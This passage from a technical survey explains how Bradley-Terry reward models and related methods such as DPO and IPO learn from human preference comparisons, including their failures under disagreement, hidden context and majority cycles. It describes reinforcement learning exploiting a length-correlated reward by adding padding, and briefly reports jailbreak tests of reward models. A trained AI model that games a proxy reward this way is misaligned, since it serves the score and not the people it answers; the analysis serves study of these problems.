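which stays between 0.05 and 0.95. Their reason was that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, while the plain model makes such mistakes vanishingly rare. If a person chooses a clip that scores 6 points lower, the loss is 6.0 under the plain model but only 3.0 with the allowance, so a single slip has less influence.

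However, the new curve isn't logistic, so win totals are no longer sufficient and the fitted model needn't reproduce them. A gap between observed and expected wins counts only 29 per cent as much in a pair whose rewards differ by 4 points as in a pair with equal rewards. The allowance also doesn't keep rewards finite, because the likelihood of an undefeated clip's record still rises with its reward. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network parameters as well, which does limit the rewards.

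Ouyang and colleagues used the loss without the allowance for random answers. To collect comparisons faster, they asked labellers to rank four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs aren't independent, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. If people judged the six pairs from four equally good responses independently, their answers would contain at least one cycle 62.5 per cent of the time.

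When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once and averaging their losses, so a ranking of nine responses didn't count six times as much as a ranking of four. Averaging limits the influence of correlated pairs, but the loss still treats each pair as a separate judgment.

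In a test with five groups of labellers, the reward models predicted 72.4 per cent of the preferences of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 per cent for labellers in a group left out of training. Labellers preferred the finished InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 per cent of the time. This shows that the whole procedure worked, but not that the Bradley-Terry loss was better than another loss would have been.

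### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The loss is still standard for reward models that output a score. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a paper from Meta, Nikulkov (2026) describes the usual method as training a language model with the Bradley-Terry loss on its output at the end of each response. With this method, accuracy on held-out pairs from a public data set rose from 83.9 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 93.5 per cent at 32 billion. Nikulkov adds terms to the loss to make scores in the middle of a response meaningful, but keeps the Bradley-Terry term. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) also presents Bradley-Terry as the standard framework.

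Regression reward models learn from ratings instead of comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), from NVIDIA, collected preferences for responses that already had ratings, which allowed the first comparison of Bradley-Terry and regression models on matched data. Its final model, which combined the two methods, ranked first among more than 140 on the RewardBench benchmark in October 2024.

Generative reward models write a critique and then give a verdict. *RRC* (2026) treats them as one of the two main types, alongside models that output a score. According to *CAMEL* (2026), scores are stable and take little compute but are hard to interpret, whereas written judgements show their reasoning but take more compute the longer they are. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines the two.

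Developers often train generative models by rewarding verdicts that agree with human choices. This method is weak because a guess between two responses is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that correct verdicts often came with flawed critiques, in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They got better results by also rewarding critiques that resembled human ones.

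A generative model that compares two responses directly doesn't have to follow Good's rule, or even avoid cycles, so it makes weaker assumptions about preferences than a Bradley-Terry reward model. But reinforcement learning usually needs a number for each response, so developers must still turn the comparisons into scores.

### One comparison per response

Reward modelling usually has far fewer comparisons per item than a sports league or a leaderboard. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, note that each language model on Chatbot Arena had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, N responses typically have only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one pair.

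Suppose labellers compare two responses to each of 1,000 prompts. If every response had its own strength, Ford's condition would fail for every prompt, and each winner's fitted strength would be infinite relative to the loser's. A prior would make the estimates finite, but all the winners would get the same score and so would all the losers. These scores would contain no more information than the original choices, and they could not be used for reinforcement learning, which needs scores for responses that nobody has judged.

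A reward model avoids this problem by computing every score with the same parameters, so training on one pair can change its score for any other response. Sun and colleagues trace this idea to A. Springall, who in 1973 modelled log-strength as a weighted sum of an item's measured characteristics. With this approach, a sports analyst can estimate a new team's strength from its players or budget before it has played a game.

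### What the fitted reward must match

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = Σ_k θ_k φ_k(x, y), where each φ_k is a number that describes the response and θ_k is its weight. The features might be the numbers in the last layer of a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) report that LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features, and show that fitting this reward is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

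For comparison c, let φ_k⁺(c) and φ_k⁻(c) be feature k of the chosen and rejected responses, and p_c the model's probability for the choice the labeller made. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so at the maximum of the likelihood

Σ_c (1 − p_c) [φ_k⁺(c) − φ_k⁻(c)] = 0

for every feature k. Rearranging gives

Σ_c φ_k⁺(c) = Σ_c [p_c φ_k⁺(c) + (1 − p_c) φ_k⁻(c)].

The left side is the total of feature k over the chosen responses. The right side is the expected total if the choices followed the model's probabilities. This is the observed-equals-expected condition again, with features in place of wins.

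The original condition is the special case in which each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others. The total of response i's feature over the chosen responses is then the number of comparisons that i won, and the expected total is Σ_j m_ij p_ij.

The maximum-entropy derivation also works here if we fix the expected feature totals instead of the win totals. The multipliers are then the weights θ_k, and the result is the logistic formula with this reward. The feature totals are also sufficient, so with 4,096 fixed features, 4,096 totals contain all the information in the choices about the weights, however many comparisons there are.

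Real reward models satisfy the condition only approximately. Training usually also changes the network's inner layers, so the features depend on the data and no fixed list of totals is sufficient. The final layer would still satisfy the condition if training ran until the loss stopped falling, but developers usually stop earlier or add a penalty. If some set of final-layer weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up those weights always lowers the loss, so training never reaches a minimum and the rewards grow without limit.

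A feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses and cancels out. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore leave the zero point of each prompt's rewards arbitrary, so they can't determine whether a good answer to one prompt deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

### A feature that accompanies preference

The condition applies to every feature in the reward, whether or not it influenced the labellers. Suppose they judge 100 pairs in which one response is 100 words longer than the other. They care only about correctness, but the longer response is more often correct.

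| Pairs | Number | Longer response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer response is correct | 50 | 45 |
| Both are equally correct | 50 | 25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** |

If length is the only feature, the longer response's expected number of wins under the model must be 70, so σ(θ) = 0.7 and every extra 100 words adds 0.85 to the reward. Reinforcement learning could then raise the reward by 4.2 by adding 500 words of padding. The model would predict that people prefer the padded response 98.6 per cent of the time, although these labellers would be evenly split.

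If we add a feature for correctness, the best fit gives it a weight of 2.20 and length a weight of zero. The expected number of wins for longer responses is 45 + 25 = 70, so the model still matches the total for length, but correctness now explains it. The condition therefore guarantees that the reward model reproduces how often longer responses win, but not that it does so for the right reason. A network can measure length far more easily than correctness, so it may well rely on length.

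Chatbot Arena's style control keeps a length term like this one out of its ranking, whereas an ordinary reward model includes any effect of length in the score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes excessive length as a problem for all the preference-learning methods it surveys, and attributes it to biased rewards combined with weak limits on how far the language model can change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a length penalty, or separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and safety. A penalty would help in this example, but it has the same drawback as style control if longer answers are more useful.

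### Is the Bradley-Terry loss necessary?

Sun and colleagues give a theoretical justification for fitting Bradley-Terry rewards with so few comparisons per response. They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the response's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. They prove that a suitable neural network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The estimated differences in reward also become accurate, except when one response is almost certain to win. A small error in a probability near 1 corresponds to a large error in the reward difference, so Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of similar quality.

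The theorem shows that the method can work, but not why it works with realistic amounts of data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where s depends mainly on how smooth the reward is. If s is 4 and d is 4,096, halving the bound takes 2^1025 times as many comparisons. Practical reward models presumably do much better because the reward depends on relatively few directions in the embedding.

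Sun and colleagues also argue that accurate probabilities are unnecessary. If a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the order of the rewards matters, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would select the same response.

This led them to try a simpler method. They label every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, ignore the pairing, and train any standard classifier to predict the label. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to be chosen over the responses it is typically compared with, which is close to its Borda score. The classifier's log odds serve as the reward.

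A classifier that ignores the pairing and has a separate feature for each item would reproduce each item's win rate. In the earlier example with players Q, R, S and T, it would rank S above R because S faced weaker opponents. Choosing pairs at random largely avoids this problem.

Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. Classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance also fell less as the number of wrong labels rose. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the paper, reports that classifiers also generally did better on two more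 data sets.

Existing reward models provided the labels in these experiments, with simulated errors. In the runs that varied the error rate, the probability of a correct label was a logistic function of the difference in reward, exactly as Bradley and Terry assumed. The classifiers' advantage is therefore surprising, and it can't be due to the formula being wrong. It may reflect how the networks learn from noisy data. The experiments don't show which method copes better with labels from real people, who may disagree systematically.

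Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. Such comparisons provide the missing information about how rewards for different prompts relate. But a reward model can compare a poem with an answer about tax more easily than a person can, so the benefit could be smaller with human labellers.

### Direct preference optimisation

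In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual RLHF objective.

Let q(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and q_0(y|x) the same probability before this stage of training. (Most papers write these with the letter π, which stands for strengths here.) The objective is to maximise

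E[r(x, y)] − β KL(q ‖ q_0),

where E is the average over the responses the language model gives. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(q/q_0) over the same responses. It is zero if training hasn't changed the model and grows as q moves away from q_0. The positive number β controls how strongly this counts against the model.

For each prompt, define

q*(y|x) = q_0(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

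where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting r = β log(q*/q_0) + β log Z(x) turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(q ‖ q*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is largest when q = q*, so q* is the best policy, as researchers call a language model's rule for choosing responses.

The same substitution gives the reward in terms of the policy. In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

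−log σ(β log[q(y⁺|x)/q_0(y⁺|x)] − β log[q(y⁻|x)/q_0(y⁻|x)]).

The quantity β log(q/q_0) acts as a reward, so training the language model also fits a Bradley-Terry model. In experiments with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or outperformed RLHF with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

If β is 1 and the original model gives all responses the same probability, the new model q* gives each response a probability equal to its share of the total strength, which is Luce's rule for choosing from a set. A smaller β exaggerates differences in strength. With β = 0.1, a response twice as strong as another becomes 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely.

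The formula also limits Sun and colleagues' argument that only the order of rewards matters. Order is enough to pick the best of many responses, but with a KL penalty the size of the differences matters too. Suppose β is 1 and three responses start with equal probabilities. If their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the best response ends up with a probability of 67 per cent. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 10, the order is the same but the probability is 99.98 per cent.

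DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy only if the language model can represent the best policy. When it can't, DPO's result depends on which pairs appear most often. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which one pair had 50 comparisons and the other two pairs had five each. DPO put the responses in the wrong order and lowered the average reward, but it raised the average when each pair had ten comparisons. The reward implied by a DPO model may also be less accurate than a separate reward model. In Nikulkov's tests with the 32-billion-parameter model, a DPO-style reward identified the preferred response 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for the standard reward model.

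### Near-certain preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty stops working when preferences are nearly certain. If people always prefer y to y′, the fitted difference in reward is infinite, as it is for any undefeated item. The formula for q* then gives y′ a probability of zero, however large β is.

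This can happen even when preferences aren't certain. If people prefer y 80 per cent of the time, three comparisons will all favour y about half the time, and a single comparison always makes the preference look certain. Most pairs in a preference data set have only one comparison, so the problem could be widespread. In small simulations, if a response had never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of β.

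RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory but is more robust in practice. Penalties like the one Christiano and colleagues used keep the rewards finite, so the KL penalty works as intended. Developers can also stop DPO early, but DPO lacks the protection of a separate reward model that fits the data imperfectly.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues base their solution on a more general objective. They maximise the average of Ψ(p) instead of a reward, with the same KL penalty. Here p is the probability that people prefer the model's response to an alternative, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and Ψ is the logit, this is equivalent to RLHF and DPO. The logit has no upper limit, so increasing p from 98 to 99 per cent adds about as much to the objective as increasing it from 50 to 67 per cent.

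They replace the logit with p itself, which can't exceed 1. The method is called identity preference optimisation, or IPO, and its loss for one comparison is proportional to

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h = log[q(y⁺|x)/q_0(y⁺|x)] − log[q(y⁻|x)/q_0(y⁻|x)]. DPO keeps pushing h upwards, while IPO aims for a fixed value. Suppose there are two responses, the original model gives each a probability of 0.5, and people always prefer the first. DPO raises its probability to 1 for every β. IPO raises it to 0.993 if β is 0.1, 0.622 if β is 1 and 0.512 if β is 10.

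In another example, response 4 beats each of three others 75 per cent of the time, while response 1 beats response 2 99 per cent of the time but loses to each of the other two 75 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO favours response 4 and DPO favours response 1. But if all pairs are equally common and the original model is uniform, DPO's exact solution must favour response 4, because by Zermelo's result the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate. Unequal sampling or incomplete training may explain the reported DPO result. The argument about infinite rewards doesn't depend on this example.

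IPO doesn't entirely solve the problem either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. If the data compare only two of three possible responses, policies that give the third response very different probabilities can all minimise the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, and their proof of a unique solution assumes that the comparisons cover every response the original model can give.

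### Two uses of entropy

If the original model gives N possible responses equal probabilities, the KL penalty KL(q ‖ q_0) equals log N minus the entropy of q. Maximising the objective then means maximising the average reward plus β times the entropy, and the solution is a Boltzmann distribution with reward in place of negative energy. If the original model's probabilities are unequal, the penalty favours responses that model was already likely to give.

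Including an entropy or KL term in policy training is a separate assumption from the one that leads to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the derivation of that loss, entropy measures uncertainty about which of two responses a labeller will choose, and the constraints are win or feature totals. In policy training, the entropy or KL term concerns which response the language model will write. Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty on practical grounds, saying that it keeps the language model close to responses for which the reward is accurate and preserves some variety. Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus to keep their simulated robots exploring while the reward was changing.

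Developers can use the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty separately. Choosing the best of 500 responses with a Bradley-Terry reward model involves no KL penalty, and IPO uses a KL penalty without assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. DPO combines both in one formula, where the logistic function comes from the Bradley-Terry model and the ratio q/q_0 comes from the KL penalty. An argument that the Bradley-Terry model is the least biased description of people's choices therefore has no bearing on how large β should be, or whether to have a KL penalty at all.

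## What a reward model learns when the assumptions fail

A reward model gives each response a single score, so its predictions follow the Bradley-Terry formula even when people's choices don't. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that in that case training targets the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preference probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The closest model can still rank responses in an order that most annotators would reject.

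### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Let p* be the true probability that people prefer one response to another, and p the model's prediction. For a single comparison, the KL divergence is

KL(p* ‖ p) = p* log(p*/p) + (1 − p*) log((1 − p*)/(1 − p)).

If people prefer a response 55 per cent of the time and the model predicts 37 per cent, the divergence is 0.067 nats.

The average training loss for the pair is −p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p), which equals h(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p), where h is Shannon's entropy. If f_ij is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, the average loss over the whole data set is

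Σ_(i<j) f_ij h(p*_ij) + Σ_(i<j) f_ij KL(p*_ij ‖ p_ij).

The first sum doesn't depend on the rewards, so training can reduce only the second. If the true probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, the second sum can fall to zero, and the model then predicts the true probability for every pair in the data. Otherwise some divergence always remains. More data of the same kind brings the rewards closer to their best values but can't remove that divergence.

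Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry probabilities so that no rewards could reproduce them, while leaving the closest Bradley-Terry model unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the rewards learned from each set were close to the same target, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered set and 2.8 for the original set.

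### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution p₊ and the rejected response comes independently from another, p₋. The odds that i is the chosen response in a pair containing i and j are then

p₊(i)p₋(j) / [p₊(j)p₋(i)],

which is a ratio of strengths π_i = p₊(i)/p₋(i). Conversely, for any Bradley-Terry probabilities there is a pair of distributions that produces them in this way.

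To save on labelling, a developer might take every chosen response from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. If the strong model writes a certain answer 30 per cent of the time and the weak model writes it 10 per cent of the time, the answer's strength is the ratio of the two, which is 3. The Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the reward measures only how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write an answer. If the strong model uses more headings, headings will raise the reward whether or not anyone likes them.

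Independence fails, for example, when the developer makes each chosen response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating such data as a warning that the model may be wrong, but they acknowledge that independence is hard to test for long texts.

### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose 55 per cent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats B with 55 per cent of the vote and beats C by the same margin, while B always beats C. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted strengths of A, B and C are about 2.70, 4.57 and 1. B therefore gets the highest reward, although a majority of annotators prefer A to each of the other two.

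| Pair | True probability | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with A against B ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.55 | 0.371 | 0.527 |
| A beats C | 0.55 | 0.730 | 0.784 |
| B beats C | 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.766 |

With equal sampling, the divergences for the three pairs add up to 0.337 nats. Raising A's strength to 5.59 would make the prediction for A against B exactly right, but the model would then predict that A beats C 85 per cent of the time, and the total would rise to 0.449. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but no strengths reproduce all three probabilities, and the strengths with the smallest total divergence put B first.

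A response's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the others. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Here the scores are 0.55 for A, (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C. When all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, just as the fitted strengths in a complete tournament rank players by total wins.

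The result also holds in a weighted form. Suppose a developer forms each pair by drawing two responses independently, and D(j) is the probability of drawing response j. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the Borda score of i as Σ_j D(j) p*_ij, where a response has an even chance against itself. At the best fit,

Σ_j D(j) p*_ij = Σ_j D(j) σ(λ_i − λ_j).

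By the same argument as for complete tournaments, the response with the higher Borda score therefore has the higher reward.

The reward therefore depends on which responses the developer samples, even if annotators' preferences stay the same. If A and B each make up 45 per cent of the draws and C makes up 10 per cent, A and B both have a Borda score of 0.5275. If C is any rarer, with A and B still equally common, A comes first. Equivalently, A overtakes B once A is compared with B more than 4.5 times as often as each is compared with C. When that ratio is ten, the strengths of A, B and C are 3.64, 3.27 and 1.

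If the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently, even the weighted result may not hold. The best fit still makes observed wins equal expected wins, but each response has its own mix of opponents, as in a tournament with an unequal schedule.

### Near-duplicates and coverage

Every annotator in the example ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse version of B. With only A and B in the data, A would come first with 55 per cent of the vote, but adding C puts B ahead.

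Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, which tend to give the same few answers in many wordings. The number of versions in the data is weak evidence of what people want, but it can change the rewards. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which a suitably reweighted Bradley-Terry loss meets a formal requirement of robustness to near-duplicates. The weights have to be chosen carefully, though. If we give B and C half of A's weight each, B still comes first, with a Borda score of 0.6 against 0.525.

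How well a reward model works on new responses also depends on which comparisons it was trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses. Accuracy was 82 per cent for the model trained on UltraFeedback, 78 per cent for the one trained on SHP, and 74 to 75 per cent for the two trained on data that emphasised safety. The safety data gave reasonably large differences in reward, but the comparisons were less informative about the differences that mattered in the test. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not directly with people.

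### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the Borda result to hidden context, its term for anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Hidden context includes who the annotator is, what instructions they received and whether they made a mistake.

Let u(i, z) be the value of response i in context z. In each context, the annotator chooses the more valuable response, but the data contain only the average of these choices over all contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards have the same order as the Borda scores if pairs are uniformly random, data are unlimited and every response can have its own reward. They include a small penalty on large rewards so that a best fit always exists.

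They also prove that a response's Borda score is its average percentile, which is the fraction of responses that are worse than it in each context (counting ties as half), averaged over contexts. The score therefore depends on where each person ranks the response, but not on how much the person cares.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off, and that including the information lowers the answer's value by 1 unit for each of them and raises it by 10 for each poorer student. Including it raises average value by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

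Comparisons are more reliable when the hidden differences are unsystematic. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted rewards have the same order as the average values if each response's value is its average plus an independent error with the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on the errors. Thurstone's simplest model meets this requirement, so the order is right even though its normal errors make the Bradley-Terry formula slightly wrong. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet it, because opinions vary much more about the grant than about most other information.

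No better algorithm can solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method that uses only comparisons gets the order of average values wrong for some preferences, even with unlimited data. In the example with A, B and C, suppose everyone values their first, second and third choices at 1, 0.5 and 0. B then has the highest average value, 0.725. Now suppose instead that the 55 per cent value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, while the 45 per cent are nearly indifferent and value B, C and A at 1, 0.9 and 0.8. A then has the highest average, 0.91, compared with 0.505 for B. Each person's ranking is the same in both cases, so the comparisons are the same too.

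Annotators can also exploit Borda scoring by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 per cent who prefer A claim to rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.5. A's score stays at 0.55, so A now comes first.

The hidden context can even be the developer's own instructions to annotators. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer for 52 per cent of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4 per cent, and the combined one for 25 per cent. Discarding the helpfulness data isn't a solution, because the model trained only on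 harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

### Unanimous preferences and linear rewards

Social choice theorists study how to combine people's preferences into a group decision, and they judge voting rules by axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two of these axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the model ranks the preferred response higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to rank every pair as the majority does, if it can produce such a ranking.

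If every response can have its own reward, the Bradley-Terry model with equal sampling satisfies the first axiom, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. It fails the second, as the example with A, B and C shows. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward has to be a weighted sum of features, the model fails both axioms, even if every annotator's ranking comes from such a sum. It still fails both if another common convex loss replaces the Bradley-Terry loss.

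A linear reward can overrule a unanimous preference. In the following example, four responses have two features each, and annotators compare all pairs equally often.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranking of 75% of annotators | Ranking of 25% of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.01 | 10 | 1st | 3rd |
| L | 0 | 10 | 2nd | 4th |
| M | −1 | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |
| N | 0 | 0 | 4th | 1st |

The annotators disagree about whether feature 2 is good or bad, but they all like feature 1, so everyone prefers K to L. The best-fitting reward model still ranks L slightly above K. Its weights are about −0.43 for feature 1 and 0.14 for feature 2, which give L a reward of about 1.41 and K a reward 0.004 lower.

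The weight on feature 1 is negative because of M. M's record against the other responses implies a reward of about 0.57, but feature 2 alone would give it only 0.14. M is the only response with a large value of feature 1, and that value is negative, so a negative weight makes up the difference. K and L are so similar that comparisons between them have little influence. The difference between their rewards is tiny, but reinforcement learning could still do real damage by producing responses with a feature 1 of −10, which would add 4.3 to the reward even though everyone would dislike them.

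Real reward models have thousands of features and can learn new ones, so they are more flexible than this. But they still have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, and the theorem shows that agreement among annotators does not by itself guarantee that a reward model will learn their preference.

Ge and colleagues designed a different rule for linear rewards, based on Copeland's voting rule, that satisfies both axioms. Copeland's rule ranks candidates by how many of the others they beat in a majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical algorithm, which violated the axioms less often than a linear Bradley-Terry reward.

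Developers sometimes apply Copeland's rule without intending to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. In the example with A, B and C, the data would then show A always beating both rivals, and A would come first. The drawback is that a 55 per cent majority looks the same as a unanimous one.

### Majority cycles

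Sometimes no assignment of rewards can match the majority preference on every pair. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which each annotator is consistent but the majority preferences form a cycle. All three Borda scores are 0.5, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the responses equal rewards and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison.

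Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without tied votes, some reward agrees with every majority exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Agreement only requires a higher reward for the response that the majority prefers, so changing the logistic curve can't help. For three responses, about 6 per cent of all possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. If at least three labellers each rank all the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

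The result also holds if the rankings favour some responses. In this version, each labeller picks a first response with probability proportional to its strength, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The strengths must stay within fixed limits.

This theorem is less damaging to the Bradley-Terry model than it appears. In such rankings, the probability that i finishes above j is exactly π_i/(π_i + π_j), so the model is correct for the population the labellers come from. The cycles appear because a few labellers rank a very large number of responses, many of them close in strength. With enough labellers and a fixed set of responses of unequal strength, the cycles would disappear. Also, a single cycle anywhere among the responses counts in the theorem, even one among bad responses that no developer would want the language model to give.

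Cycles that remain in a large population are a more serious problem, and so are majority favourites that the model ranks second. Liu and colleagues give an example of the second problem in which three of five labellers rank one response first, but another gets a higher Bradley-Terry reward. Their example has the same structure as the one with A, B and C.

### How far rewards can stray from average welfare

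Majority votes aren't the only standard. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses response i over j with probability

σ(s(u_i − u_j)),

where s controls how reliably people choose what they like. At s = 5, someone who gives one response a utility of 1 and another a utility of 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. Each user follows the Bradley-Terry model, but the average over different users generally doesn't.

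Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method gets half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2)(1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.53 at s = 5 and about 5 at s = 10.

Their proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose s = 5 and 2.5 per cent of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority almost always choose the special response, the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time, and with these numbers every comparison in the population is even. The data therefore don't show which response is special, even though its average utility is 2.5 times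 that of any other. Any method can only guess, and with many responses it will nearly always guess wrong.

RLHF can do worse than this limit. If nothing restricts how far the language model may move from the original, RLHF trains it to always give the response with the highest Borda score. The distortion can then be as high as about s when s is large, but it never exceeds the limit squared, or 6.4 at s = 5.

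With a restriction, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. Suppose that nearly all comparisons involve a response Z. Most users love Z, like X a little and get nothing from Y, while a tiny minority love Y and care for nothing else. X and Y both usually lose to Z, but Y can win slightly more often because of the minority, so it gets a higher reward than X. If the original language model almost never writes Z, and the restriction prevents it from learning to, RLHF trains it to write Y, although X has far higher average utility. Most users prefer X when they compare X and Y directly, but there are too few of these comparisons to affect the rewards. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit for a given s.

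These are worst cases, and the proofs use carefully chosen populations. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in the common case where the compared responses come from the same language model that it then trains. They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, where the top-ranked language model could in principle give users much less average utility than a lower-ranked one.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the same gap through the effect on average welfare of giving some annotators' comparisons more weight. At the RLHF solution, these effects cancel out over the training data. But if the effect is nonzero for any single source of comparisons, a different weighting would raise average welfare.

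### Modelling the disagreement

One response is to give each type of annotator a separate reward. In a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, a fraction w_h of annotators belongs to type h, and

p_ij = Σ_h w_h σ(λ_i^(h) − λ_j^(h)),

where λ_i^(h) is response i's log-strength for type h. Fang and colleagues call these models practically appealing but notoriously difficult to analyse.

Part of the difficulty is that single comparisons don't determine the annotator types. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but the data look identical. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify annotator types in general, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three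 responses. Recording who made each comparison would also help.

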